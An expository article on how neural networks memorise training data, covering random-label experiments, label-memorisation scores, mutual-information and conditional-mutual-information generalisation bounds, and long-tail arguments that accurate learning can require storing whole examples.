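# What neural networks store of their training data: information, separability and retention

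## Fitting, interpolating and memorising: the ideas needed

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show, or very large collections of text. After training, developers can delete the examples and use the parameters alone, but the parameters were calculated from the examples and so still carry information about them. Some of this information is about general patterns that the developers wanted the network to learn, such as what cats look like. Some is about single examples, such as one odd photograph or a phone number that occurred in one document. Researchers call storing information about single examples memorisation, though they use the word for several different things. Memorisation matters for privacy,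 because training data can include medical records and private messages. It also matters for the theory of learning, because theorists long treated memorising as the opposite of learning.

### A function with adjustable parameters

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and the output is a probability for each possible label. The architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, stays fixed. Each setting of θ gives a different function, so an architecture defines a class of functions, and training picks one of them.

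Training needs a measure of how badly the current function does. This is the loss, L(θ), which is large when the network gives the correct answers low probability. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

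The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training may pass through the whole collection many times.

Details of single examples also enter the parameters through this procedure, because every step adds a quantity computed from particular examples. With the usual loss, an example the network still gets wrong contributes a large correction on every pass until the fit improves, while one it already fits well contributes almost nothing.

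### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

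This kind of training needs no human labelling, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), which derives the training calculations, describes the target sequence as the input shifted by one place. A text of n tokens therefore yields n − 1 predictions to correct. Gradient descent then raises the probability of each actual next token.

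### Interpolation and the random-label experiment

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, so that training error is zero. Statisticians traditionally saw a perfect fit as a bad sign. Real data contain noise, and a function that passes through every point fits the noise too, so they expected it to do poorly on new cases.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well image networks could memorise their training data. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a ship might be labelled as a frog. No rule connects the pictures to these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising which label goes with each picture.

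The networks still fitted the random labels. A small version of Inception, an image network, with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on new photographs. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, with the learning-rate schedule unchanged.

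Some of the fits fell slightly short of perfect. On random labels, a small AlexNet reached 99.82% and a network with a single hidden layer 99.34%. A full-sized Inception reached 95.20% on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, though the experimenters had not tuned its settings. The experimenters also kept the labels and replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks fitted the noise too, and started to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues guessed that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which would make it easier to attach arbitrary labels to them.

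This was a problem for statistical learning theory, whose guarantees rest on limits to what a class of functions can fit. When a class is too restricted to match arbitrary labels, a good score on the training data is evidence of a good score on new data, but the theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can match them. Gradient descent found the functions that fitted the random labels, so the guarantee can't be restored by arguing that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of the class. Regularisation, the standard set of techniques for discouraging overfitting, didn't account for the difference either. The network that scored 85.75% on new photographs was trained with all of these techniques switched off, and some networks fitted random labels with them switched on.

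Researchers still disagree about why networks that interpolate do well on new data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the proposed explanations, most of which hold that training tends to find the simplest function that fits the data. They argue that no theorem yet connects this kind of simplicity, which is a property of a single function rather than a class of functions, with success on new data.

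The experiment supports a narrower but firmer conclusion about memorisation, that a network can reproduce a label unrelated to anything else in the data only by storing it. The 100% on true labels does not show that the network stored them, because a network that had found a perfect rule for recognising cats and ships would also score 100%. A network can also store many labels without interpolating, as in the ImageNet run, which reached 95.20%. Training error alone therefore does not show how much a network has memorised.

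### Memorising a label and memorising an example

Suppose the training set contains a badly blurred photograph with the label "cat". Nothing in the blur suggests a cat, and no other picture in the set resembles it. If the classifier outputs "cat" for this photograph after training, it has memorised the label. It has also memorised the example if someone with access to the classifier could reconstruct the photograph, including the blur, the sofa in the background and the date stamp in the corner.

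Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what seems to be the first formal definition of label memorisation. It compares two training sets that differ in a single example. Let S be the full set and let S∖i be the same set without example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Then

mem(i) = Pr[a network trained on S outputs yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a network trained on S∖i outputs yᵢ for xᵢ]

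Both probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. If 98 of 100 networks output "cat" for the blurred photograph after training with it, and only 10 of 100 do after training without it, its score is 0.88. For a clear picture of a tabby, the two counts might be 99 and 97, giving a score of 0.02, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures in the set. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

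Computing the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, because each example needs its own set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to estimate it with fewer runs. They trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and used the same networks to estimate the score for every example, comparing those trained on the example with those that were not.

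Even a high score concerns only the label. A CIFAR10 label is one choice out of ten, while a CIFAR10 photograph is 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). A classifier could get the label of the blurred photograph right by responding to a few of the photograph's features and retain nothing else about it. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between fitting labels and encoding whole examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They point out that some older methods encode examples openly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its whole training set and gives a new input the label of the most similar stored inputs.

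In language models, memorising labels is harder to distinguish from memorising inputs. Nearly every token in a training text is the label for the tokens before it, so a model that has memorised all these labels in order can reproduce the text.

### Counting in bits

To compare a label with a photograph, or a photograph with a set of parameters, one needs a common unit. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), supplied it. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a choice among M equally likely possibilities carries log₂ M bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty about a random quantity X is its entropy:

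H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that X can take. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", it is about 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits it would be if all four were equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Shannon proved that it never exceeds H(X): on average, knowing something else cannot make X more uncertain. The difference is the mutual information,

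I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same whichever of the two is known. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so its entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A piece of paper showing the first two digits leaves 100 possibilities, or about 6.6 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the PIN and the paper is the other half of the entropy, also about 6.6 bits.

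Now let X be the training data and Y the parameters. The random-label experiment is simple enough to work out by hand. Each random label on CIFAR10 carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels together carry about 166,000 bits. Someone who has only the photographs is uncertain by the full 166,000 bits, but given the network too, they can run it on each photograph and read off every label, leaving no uncertainty. The parameters therefore carry all 166,000 bits, about a tenth of a bit per parameter.

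The network fits the true labels just as perfectly, but a person who can recognise cats and ships was never very uncertain about those labels, and so learns little about this particular data set from the network. The number of bits attributed to memorisation therefore depends on what the observer already knows.

### From a probability to a code length

Entropy and mutual information are averages over all the data sets that chance might have produced and all the networks that might have resulted from them. In practice there is usually one network and one text, so a more suitable quantity is code length, which applies to a single case.

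Suppose a language model has received the words "On the sofa" and the text to encode is "the cat purred", treated here as three tokens. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The text's code length is minus log₂ of that product, which equals the sum of minus log₂ of each token's probability.

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Code length in bits | Interval after this token |
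|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| purred | 1/8 | 3 | 0.234375 to 0.25 |
| Whole text | 1/64 | 6 | |

The last column shows why a probability amounts to a code length. It follows arithmetic coding, a compression method that *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied to large language models. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Here "the" gets the lower half. The sender likewise divides that half among the possible second tokens, and "cat" gets a quarter of it. After "purred", the interval has a width of 1/64, the probability of the text. The binary fractions that begin 0.001111 fill exactly this interval, so the six digits 001111 identify it. A receiver who has the same model and knows that three tokens are coming can make the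 same divisions and recover the text.

The count is exact because the probabilities here are powers of two. With other probabilities, the method can add a bit or two to the whole text rather than to each token. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 15.6 bits per token, or about 47 for the same three words.

The usual training loss of a language model is this code length, averaged over the training text and often given in a different unit. Gradient descent on next-token prediction therefore searches for parameters that make the training text short to encode. But this length excludes the parameters, which the receiver must already have. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. Including the model, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original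 text. A short code may therefore mean that the model captures how English works in general, or that it already contains the text.

### Three questions

The first question is how many bits a trained network stores about its own training data, beyond what anyone could know about data of that kind. The answer for a single model and a single text may differ from the average over many possible training sets.

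Which data a network stores most easily also matters. Texts of equal length can differ in how common their phrases are and in how strongly their opening words determine what follows, and images can differ in how far they lie from the rest of the training set.

To find out whether a model has memorised training data, researchers prompt it to reproduce training texts (extraction) or try to judge from its behaviour whether it trained on a given example (membership inference). A correct output does not by itself prove memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly adds two numbers but may never have seen that sum before.

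## Mutual information between training data and parameters

Let X be a training set, M the parameters of the model trained on it, and P the distribution from which the examples come. The mutual information between data and model is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

The formula applies only if both X and M are random. X is random because the photographs or documents in the training set were drawn by chance. M is random because it depends on X, and often also on chance events during training.

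Even general knowledge counts towards I(X; M), since parameters that capture what cats look like give an observer a better idea of the cat photographs in the training set. Brown and colleagues take this part out by supposing that the observer already knows P in full and lacks only the particular sample. What such an observer still learns from the model is

I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

This is excess memorisation. It covers noise, irrelevant detail and the accidents of which examples were in the set.

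The learner, unlike the observer, must not be given P. If it were, it could ignore the examples and output the best classifier for P, and its excess memorisation would be zero. Brown and colleagues therefore treat P as random too. The learner is given the possible distributions and their probabilities, but not which distribution was drawn.

### Subtracting what concerns the distribution

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, express excess memorisation as a difference:

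I(X; M | P) = I(X; M) − I(M; P)

In words, it is the information about the data minus the information about the distribution. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which allows one to count what M reveals about X and P together in either order:

I(M; X, P) = I(M; P) + I(M; X | P)

I(M; X, P) = I(M; X) + I(M; P | X)

The model depends on P only through the examples X, so once X is known, the model gives no further information about P, and I(M; P | X) is zero. Equating the two lines gives the identity.

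The size of the model sets an upper limit. Since I(X; M) cannot exceed the entropy of M, and a file of b bits has an entropy of at most b,

I(X; M | P) ≤ I(X; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ size of M in bits

The parameters of the small Inception network from the random-label experiment take up about 53 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. The CIFAR10 training photographs take up 1.23 billion bits uncompressed, so the network can store at most about 4% of that amount, regardless of how it is trained. Brown and colleagues point out that compressing a model therefore also limits how much it can memorise.

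All these quantities measure what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. A model can carry a lot of information about its training set that nobody could extract in practice.

### Two learners and 100 coin flips

Someone flips a fair coin 100 times. The list of results, X, has an entropy of 100 bits. A learner that stores the whole list as M leaves no uncertainty about X, so I(X; M) is 100 bits. Another learner stores only the number of heads. This number is a function of the list, so I(X; M) equals the entropy of the number, which is close to ½ log₂(2πe × 25), or about 4.4 bits (25 is the variance of the count). The remaining 95.6 bits are uncertainty about the order of the heads and tails.

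Because everyone knows that the coin is fair, neither learner can find out anything about P, and all of this is excess memorisation. Now suppose that the coin has an unknown bias, with every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The two learners then store the following numbers of bits:

| What the learner stores | About the flips | About the coin's bias | Excess memorisation |
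|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 6.66 | 2.74 | 3.92 |
| Whole list | 74.88 | 2.74 | 72.13 |

The list and the count contain the same information about the coin's bias, since the order of the flips doesn't depend on it. The list takes 68 more bits and is no better for predicting the next flip. But the count also contains some information that doesn't help with prediction. Coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.55 could both easily give 53 heads, and getting 53 rather than 52 is partly chance. Even an economical learner stores a few bits about such chance details of its sample, and for some tasks every accurate learner must store very many.

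### Little information, little overfitting

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, connected mutual information with performance on new data. Their theorem bounds the generalisation gap, the expected difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data:

|gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(X; M) / n)

Here n is the number of examples, and the information is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The theorem assumes the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that, for any fixed parameters, the loss on a random example is σ-subgaussian, meaning large deviations from its average are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A loss that always lies between a and b meets this condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ is ½ when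 the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The proof compares the real case with a hypothetical one in which the model is independent of the training set. In the hypothetical case, the training examples are equivalent to new data, so the expected gap is zero. Mutual information measures how far the real case departs from independence, and averaging over n examples limits how much a given departure can distort the training loss.

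The coin flips show how loose the bound can be. Suppose the coin is fair and both learners always predict the side that came up more often in the 100 flips they have seen. Their average error is 0.46 on those flips and 0.50 on new ones, so the true gap is 0.04. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.12 for the learner that stores the count, but only 0.59 for the one that stores the list, although the two make identical predictions. This is because the bound depends on all the information a model stores, including information it doesn't use to make predictions. A model that stores little information is guaranteed a small gap, but a model that stores a lot can have a small gap too.

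For large networks the guarantee is often vacuous, meaning that it permits any possible gap. The network that memorised random CIFAR10 labels carries at least 2.30 nats per example, so the theorem permits a gap of 1.07, more than the maximum of 1. The true gap was 0.90, so any guarantee of a smaller gap would have been false. With true labels, the only limit on the information that is easy to calculate is the file size of 53 million bits, which permits a gap of 19.

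*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) derives a stronger bound from the information the model carries about each example separately. The bound is the average of √(2σ² I(M; Xᵢ)) over the examples Xᵢ. For the learner that stores the count of heads, the bound falls from 0.12 to 0.05, because the count contains only about 0.007 bits about any single flip. The bound stays at 0.59 for the learner that stores the list, which contains one bit about each flip.

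### Why the information can be infinite

Suppose the examples are 100 real numbers, such as exact temperatures, and the learner stores their exact average. The average has infinitely many digits, so it rules out almost all possible training sets, and I(X; M) is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states more generally that when training is deterministic and both the data and the parameters are continuous, the mutual information goes to infinity and the bound is vacuous.

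A learner can do well on new data even when the mutual information between its training data and its output is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, discuss threshold functions, which classify a number by whether it lies above a cut-off. Classical theory guarantees that learners of thresholds do well on new data. Yet if a learner always outputs a threshold that fits its training data perfectly, then for some distribution its mutual information grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

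Computers store parameters with finite precision, which makes the mutual information finite but no more meaningful. Training with a fixed random seed always produces the same parameter file from the same data. If different training sets always produced different files, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the data from the file, and I(X; M) would equal H(X) whatever the network had learned.

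Measuring the information about one example at a time helps in some cases. The average of 100 normally distributed numbers reveals only about 0.007 bits about any one of them, because the other 99 act as noise. In a network with millions of parameters, the other examples may mask each one much less. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) identifies the number of parameters as the main obstacle to using mutual information bounds on generalization for modern models.

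### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid infinite values by asking how well an observer could recognise the training examples, rather than how well they could reconstruct them. Draw n pairs of examples from P. In each pair, a coin flip decides which one the learner trains on, and the learner never sees the other. The observer gets all 2n examples and the trained model, and tries to tell which of each pair was in the training set. If Z stands for the 2n examples and U for the n coin flips, the conditional mutual information (CMI) is

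CMI = I(M; U | Z)

Each of the n coin flips contributes at most one bit, so the CMI cannot exceed n bits. A learner that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits, even if each example is a real number with infinitely many digits.

For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most √(2 CMI/n), with CMI in nats. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a sharper result that suits interpolation:

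expected test loss ≤ 2 × expected training loss + 3 CMI/n

If a network fits every training example and has a CMI of 0.01 nats per example, its expected test error is at most 3%.

CMI stays finite because it doesn't measure how much of each example the model has kept. For a blurred photograph, it can be one bit whether a classifier has memorised only the label or every pixel. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the original I(X; M) has the opposite weakness, since a large total may come from one example stored in full or from many stored in part. CMI is therefore closer to what membership inference tests, while I(X; M | P) is closer to the amount of content that someone could in principle reconstruct.

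### Information in noisy weights

Adding noise to the parameters is another way to keep the information finite. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) treat each weight (a parameter that multiplies a signal inside the network) as a learned value multiplied by random noise, and let training adjust the strength of the noise. Noise makes the learned value harder to recover precisely, so a noisier weight holds less information.

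Their analysis splits the usual training loss into four terms. One is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows the distribution. Another is the information about the distribution that the weights have missed, and a third is the network's inefficiency in using what they hold. The last term enters with a minus sign: it is the information in the weights about the training labels beyond what the distribution determines. Training can therefore lower the loss by memorising labels. To discourage this, Achille and Soatto add a charge for information, so that training minimises

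loss + β I(w; D)

where w stands for the noisy weights, D for the data set and β for the price of a nat.

The theory predicts that a network will memorise random labels only when β is below 1. Storing one of ten possible labels lowers the loss by 2.30 nats but adds 2.30 nats to the weights, for a penalty of 2.30β. In the experiment, three different image networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR10 photographs with random labels all switched abruptly from fitting the labels to failing to fit them, at a β somewhat below 1. Achille and Soatto also trained a network on 30,000 photographs and made a growing share of the labels random. With all labels random, the weights held about 3 nats (4.3 bits) more per photograph than with the true labels. A random label carries 3.3 bits, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude.

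With true labels, the information needed to fit the data without overfitting levelled off as the training set grew. This agrees with the identity for excess memorisation. There is a limited amount to learn about a distribution, whereas memorising random labels requires the same amount of information for every new example.

The exact I(w; D) depends on how the weights would vary over all possible data sets and training runs, which is too complicated to compute. Achille and Soatto instead use an upper bound that compares the noisy weights with a fixed reference distribution. Their choice of reference leaves an arbitrary constant in the result, so their experiments measure changes in information rather than the total amount.

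Ordinary training adds no noise to the finished weights, so theorists often analyze it with "virtual" noise, which exists only in the calculation. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) still describes controlling the mutual information as the main challenge for this kind of theory. Earlier analyses commonly fixed the shape of the noise in advance, but the 2026 paper lets it depend on the course of training so far.

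### The unique information of one example

*Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) examines how much information a single example adds to a network that also trains on all the others. This quantity can also be infinite. For example, anyone who knows 99 of the 100 temperatures and their exact average can calculate the missing one.

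Let w be the weights after training on the full set and w₋ᵢ the weights after training without example i. Harutyunyan and colleagues add normally distributed noise with covariance matrix Σ to both, in the analysis only, and compare the resulting distributions. For deterministic training, this gives

unique information of example i = ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

The approximation is half the squared distance between the weights trained with example i and the weights trained without it, measured on the scale of the noise. It overestimates the exact value because the exact definition instead compares training on example i with training on a random replacement. In a toy problem with 80 data points, the exact value for one example was about 1.3 and the approximation about 3.0.

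A network's weights can change without affecting its predictions, so Harutyunyan and colleagues define a second version of the measure for predictions. It is the average squared difference between the outputs of the two networks on new inputs, divided by 2σ², where σ is the strength of noise added to the outputs. They set σ to 1 in their experiments, so the scores are meaningful only for ranking examples.

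Calculating the scores directly would take one extra training run per example. To avoid this, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, for which a formula gives the result of gradient descent. They checked the approximation by retraining without each of 1,000 examples in turn. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual changes in predictions, with and without weight decay, which here means a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

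| Network and task | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| One wide hidden layer, handwritten digits | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Small convolutional network from scratch, digits | 0.033 | 0.070 |
| The same network, pretrained on letters | 0.875 | 0.974 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.877 | 0.931 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 0.895 | 0.519 |

The approximation works when training changes the weights only a little, as tends to happen in very wide or pretrained networks. It was useless for the small convolutional network trained from scratch.

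Where the method worked, the scores were as expected for memorisation. When the experimenters gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, those examples scored higher on average than correctly labelled ones. In a task of telling pets from deer, where the pets were 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher than the dogs. The lowest-scoring images looked typical and easy. Removing low-scoring examples from a set of handwritten digits reduced accuracy only a little until more than 80% of the set was gone. After that, it reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of high-scoring examples, because many of the remaining examples were outliers.

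The last result follows because the scores measure only the unique information in each example. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy scores close to zero even if the network has stored the picture in full. Adding up the scores therefore does not give the information in the whole set. The scores also depend on the training run. They correlated at about 0.45 between two pretrained architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and at about 0.36 between runs of one network with different starting values in its last layer.

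### Averages and the single model

Averages such as I(X; M) and CMI can be a poor guide to what a single released model M has stored, which is what an auditor wants to know. Suppose a training procedure copies a million bits of its data into the parameters in one run out of 1,000 and stores nothing in the other runs. Its mutual information is about 1,000 bits, but no model it produces stores that amount.

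An auditor can't estimate even the average, because that would mean drawing new training sets and training a network on each. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, note that Shannon's measure can't be computed from a single data set. They measure the information in one trained network by how precisely someone would have to record its weights to preserve its performance. A weight that can change freely without raising the loss then holds no information. This works for a single large network, but the number of bits depends on a code that the researcher chooses. Achille and colleagues focus on how that number changes with the required precision rather than on its value.

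Smoothed unique information also concerns one actual data set. But calculating it requires the training data and details of the training procedure. Artificial noise replaces the variation between runs that the original definition averages over.

### When the bounds are vacuous

CMI removed the infinities, but recent theorems show that it does not always give useful bounds when learning succeeds, as theorists had hoped it would. Most of these theorems concern stochastic convex optimisation, which means minimising an average loss that is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, as in logistic regression. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, but in convex problems theorists can calculate how many examples learning needs and compare that number with the bounds.

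Livni (2023) proved in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that accurate learning in this setting can require mutual information that grows with the number of parameters, although the number of examples needed does not. So with enough parameters, Xu and Raginsky's bound is vacuous for learners that do well on new data.

Attias and colleagues showed that the problem extends to CMI. A good learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to get within ε of the lowest possible loss. Attias and colleagues constructed problems in which every learner this accurate has, for some distribution, a CMI of at least the order of 1/ε². If such a learner uses no more examples than necessary, CMI/n stays above some constant, and so does the bound on the gap, even though the true gap shrinks with ε. Measuring the information about each example separately doesn't solve this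 problem.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, derive a bound that works on these examples. They project the parameters onto a random space with far fewer dimensions, round the result, and apply the CMI bound to this compressed model. They then add a term for the difference between the generalization gaps of the compressed and original models. On the problems that Attias and colleagues constructed, the new bound shrinks at the correct rate, in proportion to 1/√n.

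Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which Attias and colleagues proved that learners with a low test loss must reveal which examples they trained on. Sefidgaran and colleagues' compressed model has a similar gap between training and test loss, but its test loss need not be low. A model that ignores its data, for example, has no gap but may still predict badly.

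Another possible way to get a smaller CMI is to measure less of the model's behaviour. The observer might see only one number for each pair of examples, the difference between the model's losses on the two. Processing a model's output cannot add information, so this gives the smallest CMI of the usual variants. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that for some distribution, even these differences must carry on the order of n bits if the model is accurate. The theorem covers linear predictors that have at least about as many parameters as examples and are trained with a class of smooth convex losses, including that of regularised logistic regression.

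A simple case shows where the mutual information comes from. Let each example be a list of d values, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin flip, and let the learner store the average of its n examples, which is equivalent to keeping a count of heads for each of d coins. Each training example makes up 1/n of the average, so multiplying it by the average entry by entry and adding up the products gives about 1/n. For a fresh example the result is zero on average, with random fluctuations of about 1/√(nd). A single count reveals little about any one example, but this sum combines all d counts. If d is 64 times n, a training example's contribution is eight times the size of the fluctuations, and an observer can usually tell which of two examples was in the training set.

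For the learners in the theorem, the usual bounds based on loss differences stay above a constant, while the true gap is at most on the order of 1/√n. This happens because the bounds multiply the information by the largest possible difference, while typical differences are only about as large as ε. Yueksel shows that scaling by the typical size instead gives a bound of the right order on average, but the typical size without the information term gives an equally good bound. Noise added to the loss differences hides the training examples only if it is much larger than ε. With noise about as large as ε, each pair still reveals a constant fraction of a bit.

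## When accurate learning requires storing details of examples

The argument that accurate learners sometimes have to memorise assumes that data fall into many subgroups, such as photographs of one species of bird seen from below, and that many subgroups have only one example in the training set. It also assumes that rare subgroups together make up a large share of future data, so a learner that does badly on them falls well short of the best possible accuracy. If these assumptions hold, an accurate learner has to memorise the labels of many single examples. If the learner also cannot tell which features of a single example are typical of its subgroup and which are accidental, it has to store most of the example.

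### The long tail

Feldman worked out the part of the argument that concerns labels. In many collections of images and text, a few subgroups are very common and a great many are rare, forming the "long tail" of the data. A standard model is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Samples from such distributions contain many singletons, each the only example from its subgroup.

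In Feldman's basic model, all examples of a subgroup have the same label, and the learner does not know in advance how frequent any particular subgroup is. A model with the wrong label for a subgroup errs on every future example from it. The expected cost is therefore the subgroup's expected frequency, given how often it occurred in the training set. For a singleton in a training set of n examples, this is

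c₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. A subgroup of frequency α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so c₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appeared once. Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + c₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The full theorem has similar terms for subgroups that appeared twice, three times and so on. The lowest possible error is the error the best learner would make with the same data.

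When 50,000 training examples are drawn from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 subgroups, about 17% of them are singletons, meaning the only example from their subgroup. Each singleton the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guessed at the singletons would get nine in ten of them wrong, putting its error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error of about 15%.

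The figure of 0.47/n is an average over very different cases. Some singletons come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to appear again. Others are outliers from subgroups so rare that remembering them is almost useless. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it can only be sure of keeping the useful singletons if it also keeps the outliers.

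Brown and colleagues describe an extreme case. For a training set of n examples, half of the data comes from about n subgroups with a frequency of 1/(2n) each, and the other half from about 2ⁿ subgroups so rare that none is likely to appear twice. A training set of 100 examples has about 80 singletons, meaning examples that are the only one from their subgroup. About 30 come from the more common subgroups and affect 15% of future examples, while about 50 come from the very rare ones and affect almost none. A learner must store all 80 to get the benefit of the 30.

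The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If labels are usually right, a learner with only one photograph of a subgroup should fit its label even when that label is wrong, because it has no evidence against it. When a subgroup has many examples, the other labels show which one is wrong, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

Two conditions limit the result. First, fitting a singleton counts as label memorisation only if the other examples do not already predict its label. Second, no two real photographs are identical, so fitting one improves accuracy only if it changes the predictions for similar photographs. Feldman proves that fitting has this effect in linear classifiers when the subgroups are sufficiently uncorrelated, and argues that it is likely to in deep networks.

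### From labels to whole examples

Brown and colleagues extended the argument from labels to content, using two artificial tasks in which each example has up to d bits.

One task is cluster labelling, a simplified version of image classification. Each subgroup, or cluster, has fixed values for a small random subset of the d features. The remaining features are set by coin flips, separately for each example. The learner has to say which cluster a new example comes from. With one training example per cluster, the learner can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to compare the new example with all d bits of the old ones. A second example helps, because any feature that differs between the two must be irrelevant. With about log d examples, almost all the features that still match across them are fixed ones, so the learner can store a few of those and discard everything else.

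The other task, next-symbol prediction, is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subgroup has a hidden reference string of d random bits. An example contains the subgroup's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The label is the next bit, which the noise may also flip. A new example from the same subgroup could stop at any position, so the learner has to keep the whole training string to predict the next bit. This includes the flipped bits, since one noisy copy does not show which bits are wrong.

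The proof for this task treats learning as a game between two people. Alice sees one training string and sends Bob a message, which plays the part of the model. Bob sees the beginning of a new string and has to give the next bit. Suppose he gets Alice's bits wrong a fraction γ of the time. Then his average uncertainty about each of her bits is at most h(γ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. Her string and its label have (d + 1)/2 bits on average, so the message must carry at least

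(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(γ)) bits

As Bob's errors disappear, the message has to contain the entire string.

The general theorem states that for every n and d there are tasks on which any learner with close to the lowest possible error satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The notation Ω(nd) means at least some fixed fraction of nd, and the training set has at most about nd bits. The left side is excess memorisation, so all of this information is about the particular sample. The theorem applies to every training algorithm and every kind of model.

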